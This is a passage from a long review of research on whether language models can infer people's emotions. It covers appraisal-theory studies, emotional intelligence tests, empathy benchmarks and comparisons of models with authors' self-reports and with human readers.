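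A classifier that predicted the emotion from the appraisals achieved an F1 score of 0.26 with people's ratings and between 0.63 and 0.80 with the models' ratings. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and wrongly assigned labels. Tak and Gratch found the same pattern with GPT-4, and this result extends it to new scenarios and eight other models.

The models also drew simpler distinctions between emotions. A classifier needed the equivalent of about three or four appraisals to tell two emotions apart using the models' ratings, but about nine using people's. When asked which appraisals best separate a pair of emotions, the models gave answers that partly matched the differences in their own ratings, with a rank correlation of up to 0.55. For people the correlation was only 0.06, so they apparently couldn't say which appraisals distinguished their own emotions.

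Some of the contrast again comes from comparing one rater with many. Each scenario had fewer than four human ratings per appraisal on average, and these came from different people, so the spread in the human ratings reflects random noise and differences between individuals as well as differences between scenarios. The human ratings agreed only modestly, and their averages had a reliability of 0.44 out of a possible 1. The researchers report that their findings hold when they control for sampling noise. People's individual tendencies were also fairly stable from one half of their scenarios to the other (a correlation of 0.66), so much of the disagreement reflected real differences between people.

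Combining several models doesn't restore this variety. For each emotion, the eight models agreed with one another more than eight random groups of people did, and models from the same company were not detectably more alike than models from different companies. Telling the models to answer as people of different nationalities barely changed how distinct the emotions were in their ratings. Giving them personalities made the emotions less distinct, but the personalities with the largest effect also made the ratings less like those of people in general.

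When the question didn't name the emotion, the models' ratings were somewhat less distinct, but still more distinct than people's. The models also interpreted 47% of these scenarios as a different emotion from the one the author intended. A model's ratings for guilt can therefore be very consistent even if the model often differs from the author on which situations cause guilt.

To find where this regularity comes from, the researchers examined Olmo 3 7B, an open model with published versions from each training stage. Variation within each emotion was already low after the first stage, when the model learns to predict internet text. The differences between emotions grew mainly in the next stage, which used more material involving reasoning, and the final training as an assistant changed little. This suggests that the low variation within each emotion does not come from companies training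 their chatbots to sound consistent, although the evidence covers only one family of models.

A model that clearly distinguishes between emotions may not distinguish them the way people do. *Emotionally Aligned?*, a 2025 symposium paper by Hota, Zhang and Jokinen, compared models with 106 people on 11 stories. For seven basic emotions, such as joy and fear, four models' ratings explained between 60% and 68% of the variance in people's ratings. The models did worse at distinguishing anxiety, despair, irritation and rage. GPT-4o's ratings of how strongly a story would evoke each of these four emotions explained 61% of the variance, but when it had to choose a single emotion for each story, its choices explained none of the variation in people's choices. Only four stories targeted these emotions, so the exact figures are unreliable, but people mostly agreed on the answers and the models often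 chose differently.

### When the appraisal changes

In the tests so far, a model could often get the emotion right without using the appraisals. Sun, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *CAREBench*, tried to separate predicting the emotion from using the appraisals. They collected 1,000 accounts of real events, each about a paragraph long, from the people who had experienced them. The writers also explained in writing how much the event mattered to them, whether it went as expected, whether it helped or hurt them, whether they felt in control and who was responsible. They then rated 22 more specific appraisals and reported their emotions. For 500 of the accounts, five other people read each one and answered the same questions as they thought the writer would.

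The six models, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, had to predict the writer's own answers. On some measures they did better than the human observers. Claude's typical error on the appraisal ratings was about 36% of the scale's width, compared with 39% for the observers. Its F1 score for negative emotions was 0.64, compared with 0.56 for the observers. The observers did better on positive emotions, with an F1 score of 0.62, compared with 0.56 for the best model, GPT-5.2. The models often missed hope and gratitude in particular.

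The main test used cases where the writer and an observer had appraised the same event in opposite ways. One writer described the death of a friend's elderly mother and said that it "didn't really help or hurt me". An observer, answering the same question, said that it did hurt. Sun and colleagues first gave models the story with the writer's explanation, then replaced that explanation with the observer's and asked for new predictions. If a model uses appraisals, its new predictions should differ from its first ones in the same direction as the observer's ratings differ from the writer's.

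For most appraisals, the predictions of Claude, GPT-5.2 and Qwen 3.5 9B changed in much the same way as the human ratings. The predictions of Llama 3.1 8B and PsyLLM, a model trained on counselling conversations, matched these changes less reliably. EmoLLaMA was trained specifically on emotion tasks, but its appraisal ratings hardly changed when the explanations did. Yet Llama and PsyLLM had F1 scores of 0.60 and 0.59 for negative emotions, not far below Claude and above the human observers. Sun and colleagues conclude that predicting emotions accurately does not by itself show that a model can reason about appraisals.

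A chatbot helped people write their stories and asked how the situation had left them feeling, so the stories often mention the emotion. One basketball fan whose team lost, for example, wrote of having "felt upset and frustrated after the game". A model can name these emotions by finding them in the text, without inferring them from the situation. This is a weakness of the accuracy scores, and it supports the decision not to rely on them.

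It also makes the result of the main test harder to interpret. If the story still says that the writer was upset, it may be reasonable for a model to keep predicting that emotion after the explanation changes. A model also doesn't need a theory of emotion to predict a low rating for control when the explanation says "I had no control." Changes in the predicted emotions are better evidence, because the model has to connect the new explanation to a feeling. These predictions responded most consistently when the explanation changed how important the event was, or whether it was good or bad for the writer. The test also compares two people's views of an event, so it doesn't show how one person's feelings would change if her appraisal did.

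Sun and colleagues also tested whether models could supply the appraisals themselves. All six models predicted the appraisal ratings more accurately when the story included the writer's own explanations. Adding explanations written by the model made most models less accurate, and GPT-5.2's F1 score for negative emotions fell by 0.10. The models tended to exaggerate. For example, the basketball fan reported not being in control because they were watching the game from home, while Claude, answering as the fan, wrote of feeling "completely powerless and frustrated".

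This seems to conflict with Gandhi and colleagues' finding that reasoning helps. The stories may explain the difference. Amy's story includes what she wants and how much influence she thinks she has, so a model only has to combine these facts correctly. In a real account, a model has to infer much of what the writer was thinking, and reasoning from a wrong inference can make the answer worse. Gandhi and colleagues also scored models against the most popular answer, whereas Sun and colleagues used one person's answer.

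### Evidence for a learned theory of emotion

A language model has a learned theory of emotion if it has learned, from descriptions, a general account of which situations cause which feelings and can apply it to new cases. Gandhi and colleagues provide good evidence that models from 2024 had at least a simple theory of this kind. Their stories were new, the same event could lead to opposite feelings, and models could often work backwards from the feeling to the goal. A model couldn't do this with only a list of events and the emotions that usually go with them.

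The theory seems strongest on whether someone got what they wanted. Claude did poorly at inferring whether a character felt safe, and Sun and colleagues found that models had the most trouble with responsibility, control and certainty. These appraisals help distinguish similarly unpleasant emotions, such as anger, guilt and fear. Sun and colleagues point out that children also seem to learn about relevance and goals before control and responsibility, but this doesn't show that models learn the same way. Stories may just state people's goals more often than their views about who was responsible.

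The models' regularity is also compatible with a learned theory. A model applying a theory of what guilt usually involves will give similar answers for every case of guilt, and those answers can be close to the human average. They will be less useful for a particular person whose guilt is unusual. *Too Categorical to be Human* gives this as a reason for caution about emotional advice from chatbots, because the advice may suit a typical case better than the user's own.

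Tak and Gratch describe an old dispute about appraisal theory. Some psychologists think appraisals cause emotions, while others think the theory mainly describes how people explain one another's emotions. Whether a model with such a theory has learned how emotions actually arise depends partly on who is right. If the second group is, a model could match people's appraisals perfectly by learning those explanations. GPT-4's answers fit that view, because they agree more closely with readers than with the people who had the experience. But even if appraisals do cause emotions, a model could learn the connection without having had any of the feelings, because people constantly write about what they wanted, what happened and how they felt.

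## Emotional intelligence and empathy tests

Psychologists have standard tests of how well people understand emotions. Test-takers answer questions about short stories with fictional characters, and each answer counts as right or wrong. Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025), in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, gave five of these tests to six language models. The models averaged 81% correct, while people in the tests' original validation studies had averaged 56%.

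Researchers often discuss results like these as evidence about empathy, a word that covers at least three things. Cognitive empathy is knowing what someone feels, affective empathy is sharing the feeling, and compassion is caring about the person and wanting to help. A person can have one without the others. A con artist may know how frightened his victim is and use that fear against her. Someone else may be so upset by a friend's grief that he avoids the friend.

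A written test can measure cognitive empathy fairly directly, because a test-taker can state what someone feels. It can't measure affective empathy this way, because a test-taker can answer that a character is sad without feeling sad. People can report their own feelings in questionnaires, but *Why We Need a New Framework for Emotional Intelligence in AI* (Parks, Atluru and colleagues, 2025) objects to giving these to models, because many of the statements presuppose that the test-taker has experiences. Correctly choosing the action that would help someone doesn't show compassion either, because a test-taker can do so without caring about the person.

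Researchers define affective empathy in different ways. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) defines it as the ability to produce a response that suits the other person's feeling, which a model could do without sharing that feeling. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models tend to be better at cognitive than affective empathy, and treats affective empathy as implying something closer to genuine feeling. Two scores for "affective empathy" may therefore measure different abilities.

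### The five tests

Schlegel and colleagues tested ChatGPT-4, ChatGPT-o1, Copilot 365, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 and January 2025. Each model took each test ten times. The table shows the average scores and the score expected from random guessing.

| Test | What the test-taker chooses | Source of the right answer | Guessing | People | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
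| Situational Test of Emotion Understanding (STEU), 42 items | The emotion a person most likely feels, or its most likely cause | Appraisal theory | 20% | 60% | 78% |
| Geneva Emotion Knowledge Test (GEMOK-Blends), 20 items | The two emotions that a character in a longer story feels | Theory and research on the signs of each emotion | 20% | 67% | 85% |
| Situational Test of Emotion Management (STEM), 44 items | The most effective action for someone in an upsetting situation | Expert judgement | 25% | 52% | 78% |
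| Geneva Emotional Competence Test (GECo), Regulation, 28 items | Two thoughts they would have in a stressful situation at work | Theory of helpful and harmful ways of coping | 50% | 56% | 86% |
| GECo, Management, 20 items | What they would do about another person's emotion at work | Conflict management theory | 20% | 45% | 75% |

The gap between models and people is 18 points on the two tests of understanding emotions and 30 points on the two GECo tests. The GECo gap may be larger because the questions are about what test-takers would think or do themselves, and people don't always do what they know is best. In one Regulation item, a boss complains about neglected work after the test-taker has finished an important project. Someone who admits they would think the boss is always unfair loses marks, even if they know that dwelling on this won't help. Models probably treat the question as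 one about the best response, so the GECo tests may partly compare people's habits with models' knowledge.

The original samples were also not very representative. Most were students, and some were university staff or online workers. When Schlegel and colleagues later tested 467 adults from the United States and Britain, using shorter versions of two tests, the average score was 62%. Many people also score well above average. If the original scores followed a bell curve, about 8% of people matched the models' average on the STEU and about 16% on GEMOK-Blends.

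Having test items in their training data could have raised the models' scores, a risk that *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) describes for established psychological tests in general. Full item lists for the STEU, STEM and GEMOK-Blends are online. The GECo Regulation items are under copyright, which may have kept most of them out of the training data. But the models did about as well on those items as on the other tests after allowing for guessing, so memorised answers probably don't explain most of the result.

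### How a right answer is fixed

The characters in these tests are fictional, so the right answers can't come from asking them how they felt or seeing whether an action helped.

In one STEU item, an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace, and the test-taker chooses whether Alfonso most likely feels joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness. The STEU's answers come from a version of appraisal theory in which relief follows when something unpleasant ends, so the right answer should be relief. But a man who had dreaded going to work for years might feel joy, and a test-taker who chose joy would get no credit. A high score on this kind of test shows that someone can apply the theory, or the everyday understanding of emotions that it describes.

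A theory's answers can also differ from most people's, as the theory-based labels did for one set of stories in Gandhi and colleagues' study. Parks and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which people reviewed some of a model's "wrong" answers on the STEU, and some of those answers seemed reasonable.

Other tests rely on experts. The University of Geneva's *Could AI understand emotions better than we do?* (2025), a press release about Schlegel and colleagues' study, gives the example of Michael, whose colleague has stolen his idea and is being praised for it. Michael can argue with the colleague, talk to his superior, silently resent the colleague or steal an idea back. The right answer is to talk to his superior.

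Going to the superior makes sense because the superior might be able to correct the mistake, whereas resentment changes nothing, stealing an idea makes things worse, and an argument may not get Michael the credit. But it could be bad advice if the superior is the colleague's close friend, or if Michael can't prove that the idea was his. The question leaves these details out, so test-takers have to assume a typical office, and a high score shows that they agree with experts about what usually works.

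The third method uses the majority or average opinion as the correct answer. In SECEU, a test of emotional understanding, test-takers rate how strongly a character feels several emotions, and the standard comes from the answers of 541 university students, according to *Humanizing LLMs* (2025). A high score means the ratings are close to the average student's, so someone who notices something most students miss will lose marks. A program that always gives the typical answer will do very well, as it would under the majority scoring in Gandhi and colleagues' study.

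All three methods give credit for knowing the accepted view of emotions, whether it comes from psychologists or the public. This knowledge is useful because the accepted view is often right. A model trained on people's writing should have it, because people write about emotions constantly. To find cases where the accepted view is wrong about someone, researchers would need that person's own report, which is the standard for measuring empathic accuracy.

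These tests also can't reward a model for noticing that a person is unusual. *The Personalization Trap* (2025) gave models the STEU and a version of the STEM along with information about a user, on the basis that the correct answers should not change with the user's identity. This is reasonable for detecting bias, but people in the same situation often feel different things, and a test with one right answer per situation can't account for these differences.

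Earlier tests of language models had similar limits. In 2023, Elyoseph and colleagues found that ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, scored above the human average on the Levels of Emotional Awareness Scale. Test-takers write about how characters would feel and get more points for specific, complex descriptions of emotion. An articulate answer can therefore score well even if the character would feel something else.

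EQ-Bench, also from 2023, has 60 questions. In each, a model reads a dialogue written by GPT-4 and rates the strength of the characters' emotions from 0 to 10. Experts chose the reference ratings. EmoBench, from 2024, has 400 handwritten multiple-choice questions about what people feel and what to do about it. Models did worse than people on EmoBench, unlike on Schlegel and colleagues' five tests.

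### Tests written by ChatGPT

In their second study, Schlegel and colleagues had ChatGPT-4 write new versions of the five tests. They first gave it the correct answers to the questions it had missed, then asked it for new scenarios, answer options and correct answers. In total, 467 adults each took the original and new versions of one test.

The average scores were almost the same, at 62% on the originals and 63% on the new versions, but scores on some tests differed greatly between versions. People scored 93% on ChatGPT's STEM items, compared with 69% on the originals, so many of the new items were too easy. On GEMOK-Blends they scored 47% on the new items and 68% on the originals. Because ChatGPT also wrote the answer key, a low score could mean that an item was hard or that the key was wrong.

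Another 434 people compared ChatGPT's scenarios with the originals and rated 88% as not very similar to any of them, so ChatGPT had not simply reworded the old tests. People's scores on the two versions had an average correlation of 0.46, which suggests that the versions measured some of the same abilities. The new versions were slightly less varied, though. Cronbach's alpha, which shows how consistently a test's items measure a single ability, was only 0.11 for the new STEU items, and it was also low for the original items, at 0.41.

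This study is better evidence of a learned theory of emotion than the first, because ChatGPT had to invent situations and connect them to suitable feelings or actions. But it had just seen dozens of examples with their answers, and the participants' scores depended on agreeing with ChatGPT. The study shows that ChatGPT could produce new cases that mostly fit the accepted view, but doesn't test whether that view is right about any particular person.

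### What the authors and critics conclude

Schlegel and colleagues conclude that the models' answers are consistent with accurate knowledge of emotions and how to manage them. They count this as cognitive empathy and say that their findings don't address affective empathy. In *Can Large Language Models reason about emotions like humans?*, an article for general readers, they make the slightly stronger claim that solving and writing the tests both reflect "a high level of conceptual understanding". They also think many applications don't need affective empathy, because a chatbot can give good advice and help people feel heard without it.

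The researchers acknowledge that the test questions are clearer than most real conversations and that the tests come from Australia and Switzerland, so the answers may not suit other cultures. They also suggest that models have an advantage because, unlike people, they aren't affected by mood or tiredness.

Live Science's *New study claims AI 'understands' emotion better than us* collected several objections, mostly from people in technology businesses rather than emotion researchers. Taimur Ijlal, a security specialist, said beating a person on such a test meant a model "gave the statistically expected answer more often". Marcos Alves, whose company makes an assistant for lorry drivers, replied that multiple-choice tests are simplified but still useful for checking whether a model can recognise emotional cues.

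Ijlal's objection fits the way these tests choose their answers, but people can also score well by knowing the expected answer. Psychologists still use the tests to measure emotional intelligence, partly on the grounds that people with more of this knowledge tend to do better in other ways. For example, Schlegel and colleagues cite research that others see such people as warmer and more competent during conflicts at work. A model's score would be similarly informative if models that did well on the tests also handled emotional conversations well. Frances and Ruffalo (2026), two psychiatry professors writing in *Psychiatric Times*, doubt that current chatbots do, and argue that they need significant retraining and redesign to be emotionally intelligent "in practice, not just on paper".

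### Accurate answers and empathic replies

Many benchmarks measure how empathic a reply sounds to its reader, rather than how accurately the model identifies what someone feels. A reply can sound warm or cold whether or not it identifies the feeling correctly.

The result also depends on who judges the reply. In EmotionQueen, from 2024, GPT-4 both wrote the users' statements and graded the replies. In SAGE, from 2025, a language model plays the user and scores the user's emotions as they change during the conversation. Parks and colleagues warn that a model used as a grader may favour models from its own family, and that a simulated user may not react as a person would. SAGE's developers did check its scores against questionnaires that counselling psychologists use to assess relationships.

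*HEART* (2026) compared people and models in emotional support conversations. Roughly 78.7% of the time, leading models agreed with human evaluators about which of two replies was more empathic, compared with about 50% for guessing. Some models wrote replies that seemed more empathic than the average person's. *HEART* attributes this to warm, fluent writing, and finds that people used a wider range of strategies than models and paid more attention to context.

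Agreement with human judges doesn't guarantee that a score measures empathy, because the judges have biases. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that people tend to rate longer replies as more empathic, whatever they contain. A model that also favored longer replies would agree with people more often.

Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented*, scored accuracy and open-ended replies separately. Their benchmark, FACET, has 480 items in Chinese and English. The questions with a correct answer cover recognising and predicting emotions, judging what is socially appropriate and assessing how serious a crisis is. For open-ended replies, the researchers calculated Elo ratings from comparisons between pairs of models. A higher rating means more success against the other models. The table shows the English results for nine models, all from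 2025.

| Model | Correct answers | Elo rating for replies |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57.4% | 1041 |
| GPT-5 | 53.8% | 949 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 53.4% | 1079 |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 | 49.7% | 1080 |
| Grok 4 | 47.1% | 1089 |
| Kimi K2 | 46.9% | 1263 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 44.0% | 1164 |
| GLM-4.5 | 43.7% | 1150 |
| Qwen3 235B | 39.8% | 891 |

The more accurate models did not write better-rated replies. The rank correlation between the two scores is about −0.3 in both languages, which is consistent with no relationship when there are only nine models. GPT-5 was second in accuracy in both languages, but its replies came eighth in English and last in Chinese. Excluding draws, GPT-5 won only 1.4% of its English comparisons with Kimi K2.

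GPT-5's low rating seems to have been largely due to its style. In English, it had the second-highest rating for helping users regulate their emotions but the lowest for sounding natural. Lv and colleagues found that it often moved quickly from acknowledging a feeling to offering a structured list of solutions. They also found that responses with stock phrases such as "I understand how you feel" tended to get lower ratings.

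The accuracy scores also have problems. All nine models did worse in English than in Chinese, including the American ones, possibly because some of the meaning changed in translation. The hardest questions were about hidden emotions, and no model scored above 39% on them in English. In one of these questions, a senior employee calls a junior colleague's proposal immature without explaining why, and the colleague asks whether he has any specific suggestions. Most models described the colleague's emotion as grievance, but the correct answer was aversion or dissatisfaction. At least in English, the two answers are close enough that a reasonable person could choose either.

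The replies raise a similar problem. In one scenario, a woman prepares a candlelit anniversary dinner, but her husband comes home late without a gift, although he had remembered the birthday of a colleague's wife. Doubao's reply said she had "forced a smile through that dinner", and Lv and colleagues praise it for recognising her unspoken feelings. Their summary of the scenario doesn't mention a forced smile, so Doubao may have guessed. A specific guess can sound more understanding than a cautious one, but with a real user it could be wrong.

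## What the person felt and what onlookers think they felt

A guess about someone's feelings is right if it matches what that person felt, and onlookers often guess wrong. One person wrote, "I put together a funeral service for my Aunt." Most readers thought the writer was sad, but the writer had felt proud. *Where are We in Event-centric Emotion Analysis?* (2023) explains that the readers and the writer had appraised the event differently. The readers who inferred sadness thought the writer was not in control of the situation, while the writer felt in control.

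The readers' mistake was reasonable. They knew little except that there had been a funeral, and funerals usually make people sad. The writer knew how much work the service had taken and how it had gone. People rating their own feelings can draw on this kind of knowledge, while onlookers have to fill the gaps with what is typical.

People's ratings of their own feelings are also imperfect. Tak and Gratch point out that people who describe their past often choose intense events and may be unable to report accurately what they felt long ago. People also use words differently, so one person's "furious" may be another's "angry". Some of the disagreement between a person and an onlooker therefore comes from the person's report, and would remain even if the onlooker understood the person better.

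### GPT-4 compared with authors and readers

The funeral sentence comes from a collection by Troiano, Oberländer and Klinger, who asked online workers to describe an event that had made them feel a particular emotion. The workers then rated 21 appraisals of the event from 1 to 5. For 1,200 of the descriptions, five other people read the text and guessed the writer's emotion and appraisals. If a description named the emotion, readers saw a blank in place of the word.

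In their second study, from 2024, Tak and Gratch asked GPT-4 the same questions. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 means perfect agreement. The "average reader" in the table is the average of the five readers' ratings.

| Appraisal | Author and average reader | Author and GPT-4 | Average reader and GPT-4 | Among the five readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The event was pleasant | 0.813 | 0.803 | 0.911 | 0.743 |
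| The author was responsible | 0.684 | 0.655 | 0.784 | 0.583 |
| It took a lot of energy to deal with | 0.441 | 0.478 | 0.720 | 0.358 |
| The author anticipated the consequences | 0.295 | 0.158 | 0.352 | 0.227 |
| The author accepted the consequences | 0.116 | 0.118 | 0.081 | 0.092 |
| Average of all 21 appraisals | 0.499 | 0.464 | 0.626 | 0.430 |

GPT-4 agreed more with the average reader than with the author on 20 of the 21 appraisals. The exception was whether the author had accepted the consequences, on which there was little agreement between anyone. GPT-4's choice of emotion was also closer to the readers' most common choice than to the author's own. Tak and Gratch conclude that GPT-4 has essentially learned the viewpoint of a general observer.

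But the comparison favours the readers, because their average is much less noisy than one author's rating. The Spearman–Brown formula can estimate how well GPT-4 would have agreed with a single reader. For pleasantness, the estimate is about 0.81, almost the same as GPT-4's 0.80 with the author. Across the 21 appraisals, the estimates average 0.48, compared with 0.46 for the author. GPT-4's estimated agreement is higher with a single reader than with the author on 14 appraisals, down from 20 when the readers' ratings are averaged. These figures are approximate because the formula was designed for correlations, and alpha is not quite a correlation. They still suggest that averaging produced most of the gap, and that GPT-4's ratings were only slightly closer to the onlooker's view than to the author's.

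A fairer test compares GPT-4 with human readers, who predicted the author's appraisals only slightly better. GPT-4 matched or beat the average reader on six appraisals, including how much energy the event took. It did worst, relative to the readers, on whether the author had anticipated the consequences. By the same rough estimate, one reader would have averaged about 0.38 with the author, so GPT-4's 0.46 falls between the figures for one reader and five readers.

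Ruder and colleagues compared GPT-4 with individual readers on the same 1,200 events, using root mean squared error, a kind of average error that counts large misses more heavily. In predicting the author's rating on the 5-point pleasantness scale, GPT-4 had an error of 1.11 and the typical reader had an error of 1.23. GPT-4 was also closer to the author on at least 19 of the other 20 appraisals.

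When Ruder and colleagues combined five readers' answers by majority vote, and did the same with five answers from GPT-4, the readers did better on most appraisals. This makes sense because different people make different mistakes, some of which cancel out, while GPT-4 mostly repeats its own. But voting apparently cut GPT-4's error on pleasantness from 1.15 to 0.59, which is puzzling because its repeated answers typically differed by only about 0.4 points, leaving voting little to correct. The two error figures may not have been calculated on the same basis, so the direct comparison between GPT-4 and individual readers is safer.

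Whether a model should predict what the person felt or what onlookers think they felt depends on its purpose. Tak and Gratch suggest that a storytelling model should follow general social perceptions and not endorse any one understanding of emotional experience, because there is no universal agreement about it. A model for personal therapy needs to match what the individual feels, not just what onlookers think they feel.

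### Predicting the author's own word

Researchers can also test models against felt emotion by using what people have already written about themselves. For *Fluent but Unfeeling*, Shu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) collected about 33,700 Reddit posts in which people named their own emotions, usually with phrases such as "I feel" or "I am". They removed the emotion word from each post and asked 14 models to supply it. The posts in this dataset, called EXPRESS, average 259 words, and the missing words cover 251 emotions.

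In one post, someone has won a part in a film but worries that the director will discover they have no acting experience. The missing word is "afraid", but the post also says the writer is "scared", so a model could get close without inferring the feeling from the situation. Other posts contain much weaker clues.

Shu and colleagues scored the answers in three ways. The strictest score measured how often the model gave the author's exact word. The other two used a profile of each word, which records whether people associate it with each of eight basic emotions, such as fear and joy, and with positive or negative feeling. "Angry" and "furious", for example, have the same profile. The second score measured how often the whole profile matched, and the third was an F1 score, which gives credit for partial matches. Randomly generated profiles got an F1 score of 0.322.

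| Model | Exact word | Whole profile | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, with four similar posts as examples | 36.4% | 43.6% | 0.738 |
| GPT-4o | 31.3% | 38.8% | 0.711 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26.4% | 33.8% | 0.675 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 26.8% | 34.1% | 0.667 |
| RoBERTa base | 31.8% | 36.9% | 0.658 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 21.7% | 28.5% | 0.629 |

All 14 models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores may be out of date even though the paper appeared in May 2026.

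RoBERTa, a 2019 model that is tiny by current standards and was trained only to fill in missing words, supplied the author's exact word about as often as GPT-4o did. The exact-word score therefore seems to depend heavily on predicting which word people usually write in that position, which is as much a matter of word choice as of emotion. GPT-4o did better on the F1 score, which gives some credit for near misses.

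Many of the models' wrong answers were close in meaning to the right ones. They often wrote "grateful" for "thankful", "angry" for "furious" and "afraid" for "terrified". They also overused a few words, including "anxious", "frustrated", "overwhelmed" and "relieved", where people had written "panicked", "irritated" or "disheartened". People were more likely than models to use plain words such as "happy", "sad" and "tired". Similarly, in appraisal ratings, models gave typical versions of each emotion, while people's versions varied more.

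Nobody asked human readers to fill in the blanks, so it is hard to judge whether 31% is a poor score. Choosing among 251 words is difficult, and onlookers make many mistakes even on easier versions of the task. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) used another dataset of self-reported emotions, in which human onlookers named the right emotion about half the time. Small open models scored about 40% or more after the researchers modified the procedure.

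Shu and colleagues asked three experts on emotion to judge 213 posts where GPT-4o's word and the author's had different profiles. The experts saw both words without knowing which was which and chose the one that fitted better. By majority vote, they preferred GPT-4o's word 97 times and the author's 89 times. They judged the two equally good five times and reached no majority on the other 22. They were unanimous on only 36% of the posts.

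This result suggests that GPT-4o's answers were reasonable, since experts found them at least as convincing as the emotions the authors reported. But the experts were onlookers too. When they preferred GPT-4o's word, they often said it was more specific or better fitted the definition of an emotion. When they preferred the author's, they most often said it fitted the other details in the post. A model designed to satisfy the experts could therefore give answers further from what the authors said they felt.

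Of the seven models told to think step by step, five got significantly worse and the other two, including GPT-4o, stayed about the same. This fits Sun and colleagues' finding that model-written explanations of real events usually made predictions less accurate.

### Empathic accuracy

Psychologists have long measured how accurately people judge what others feel. In a typical test of empathic accuracy, researchers film someone talking about an emotional event from their life, and the speaker reports how they felt. Other people then watch the film and estimate the speaker's feelings. Researchers compare each estimate with the speaker's report, so an estimate that differs from the report counts as wrong even if every other viewer would agree with it.

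Oded, Rubin and colleagues (2026), in *Reading between the lines*, gave this task to GPT-4, Claude, Gemini and 127 students. The models got only transcripts of the stories. Some students read the same transcripts, while others watched the videos and could also use the speakers' faces, gestures and voices. The models were at least as accurate as the students, overall and for positive and negative emotions separately.

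Oded and colleagues conclude that words alone can carry enough information for accurate judgements, and that people may not make full use of it. This seems plausible, especially for stories people tell to describe an emotional experience. Someone who is hiding a feeling, or hasn't noticed it yet, would be harder to judge from words, and their face might matter more. The students may also have missed some words through inattention, while a program processes every word.

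The abstract of the preprint, *Reading Between the Lines*, credits the models with "empathic accuracy". The journal version makes the same comparison but calls what the models do "emotional-appraisal" and keeps the older term for people. Both versions mention that empathic accuracy in people is often closely linked to emotion and motivation, which is probably why the researchers changed the wording.

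Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), in *AI can help people feel heard*, also found an advantage for AI. They mainly studied whether a reply made its recipient feel heard, and AI-written replies did this better than human ones, although the benefit shrank when recipients learned that the reply came from AI. AI was also better at detecting emotions. According to a press release from the USC Marshall School of Business (2024), the people it outperformed were untrained. This comparison is reasonable if the alternative is a stranger online, but it doesn't show that AI could outperform a counsellor.

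*Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) shows more clearly where such an advantage can come from. The researchers had 123 people in the United States upload a total of 729 of their own social media posts and choose which of 27 emotions, or "neutral", each post expressed. Six other people and five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also judged each post. The researchers combined the judgements within each group by majority vote.

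The models' F1 score was 0.40, compared with 0.32 for human readers who shared the author's age group, gender and race, and 0.28 for readers who differed on at least two of these. When the models chose an emotion, they were right 38% of the time, the same as the readers who resembled the author. They scored higher because they identified 50% of the emotions the authors had chosen, while the readers who resembled the author identified 29% and the other readers 24%.

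Majority voting probably increased this difference. One author introduced a pet dove with a smiley face and labelled the post with love, excitement and optimism. If one reader had chosen love, another excitement and a third optimism, each would have been right, but the vote would have discarded all three answers. Models' answers match one another more often than readers' do, so the vote discards fewer of them. For the typical post, the vote of the readers who differed from the author scored zero, even though those readers individually found about 35% of the author's emotions.

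The labels that authors gave their posts may also differ from what they felt while writing, because Li and colleagues asked what each post expressed. Some authors chose "neutral" for posts full of emotional language. Readers and models were most accurate when a post stated the emotion outright, using words like "happy" for joy or "thank you" for gratitude. The in-group readers matched or beat the models on grief, sadness and curiosity.

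Most of these studies used models from 2024 or earlier. The most recent, by Sun and colleagues, tested GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and there too the models had a modest advantage over human observers, and none for positive emotions. The studies support the claim that models can judge a person's feelings from text about as well as a stranger can, and sometimes better. None of them compared the models with someone who knew the person, such as a cousin who had watched the funeral being planned and might have guessed "proud" immediately.

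### Predictions for individuals and groups

In two studies, giving models demographic details about the person either barely improved their predictions or made them worse. When Li and colleagues told the models each author's age, gender and race, F1 rose by a statistically significant but very small amount, and the score for the typical post stayed at 0.40. Nowicki and colleagues found that similar details generally made predictions of picture ratings worse.

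These details may be the wrong kind of information. The age and gender of the person who arranged the funeral would do little to explain why they were proud. It would be more useful to know how they saw their own part in it, or how they had reacted to similar events. Sun and colleagues found that models predicted people's appraisals more accurately when they had the person's own explanation of what the event meant. That explanation helps with that event, but it also contains much of the answer the model is supposed to predict.

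More text doesn't necessarily help either. When Shu and colleagues gave GPT-4o 1,000 full posts, averaging 1,353 words, it supplied the right word 34.6% of the time, compared with 34.8% for excerpts averaging 353 words. The nearby sentences apparently contained most of what GPT-4o could use. Examples from other people's posts did help, and those about similar experiences helped more than random ones. But the model may have learned from them how Reddit users tend to name their feelings without learning anything about the person whose feelings it was predicting.

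None of these studies gave a model many of one person's earlier experiences, with that person's own ratings, and then tested it on new ones, so they don't show how much personal history would improve a prediction. It would probably help, because much of the difference between individuals in Ahn and colleagues' survey data was stable over time. If feelings are similarly stable, someone's past reactions should help predict their next one.

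It is also unclear whether models make larger errors for some groups than for others. Human readers in Li and colleagues' study did slightly better with writers of their own age group, gender and race, with an average individual F1 of 0.30, compared with 0.28 for readers from other groups. But the study had too few posts from each group to test how particular traits affected accuracy, and all the writers were Black, White or Asian Americans aged 18 to 59.

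EXPRESS covers far more people, but Shu and colleagues note that Reddit's users are disproportionately young men from North America and Europe. They also say their work focuses mainly on neurotypical ways of expressing emotion. Autistic people, for example, may express feelings in ways that are less common in the data. A model could score well overall and still make large errors about such a group, because its members wrote a small share of the posts.

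The best evidence on group differences concerns age. The models that Ridoy and colleagues tested were poor at predicting how older and younger adults' picture ratings differ. There is less evidence on culture. Tak and Gratch warn that people in different cultures interpret emotional situations differently, and say that researchers should repeat their studies with other groups. Such a test would need people from each culture to rate their own feelings. If outside readers rated those feelings instead, a model could score well by repeating the readers' assumptions about that culture.

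## Pain ratings

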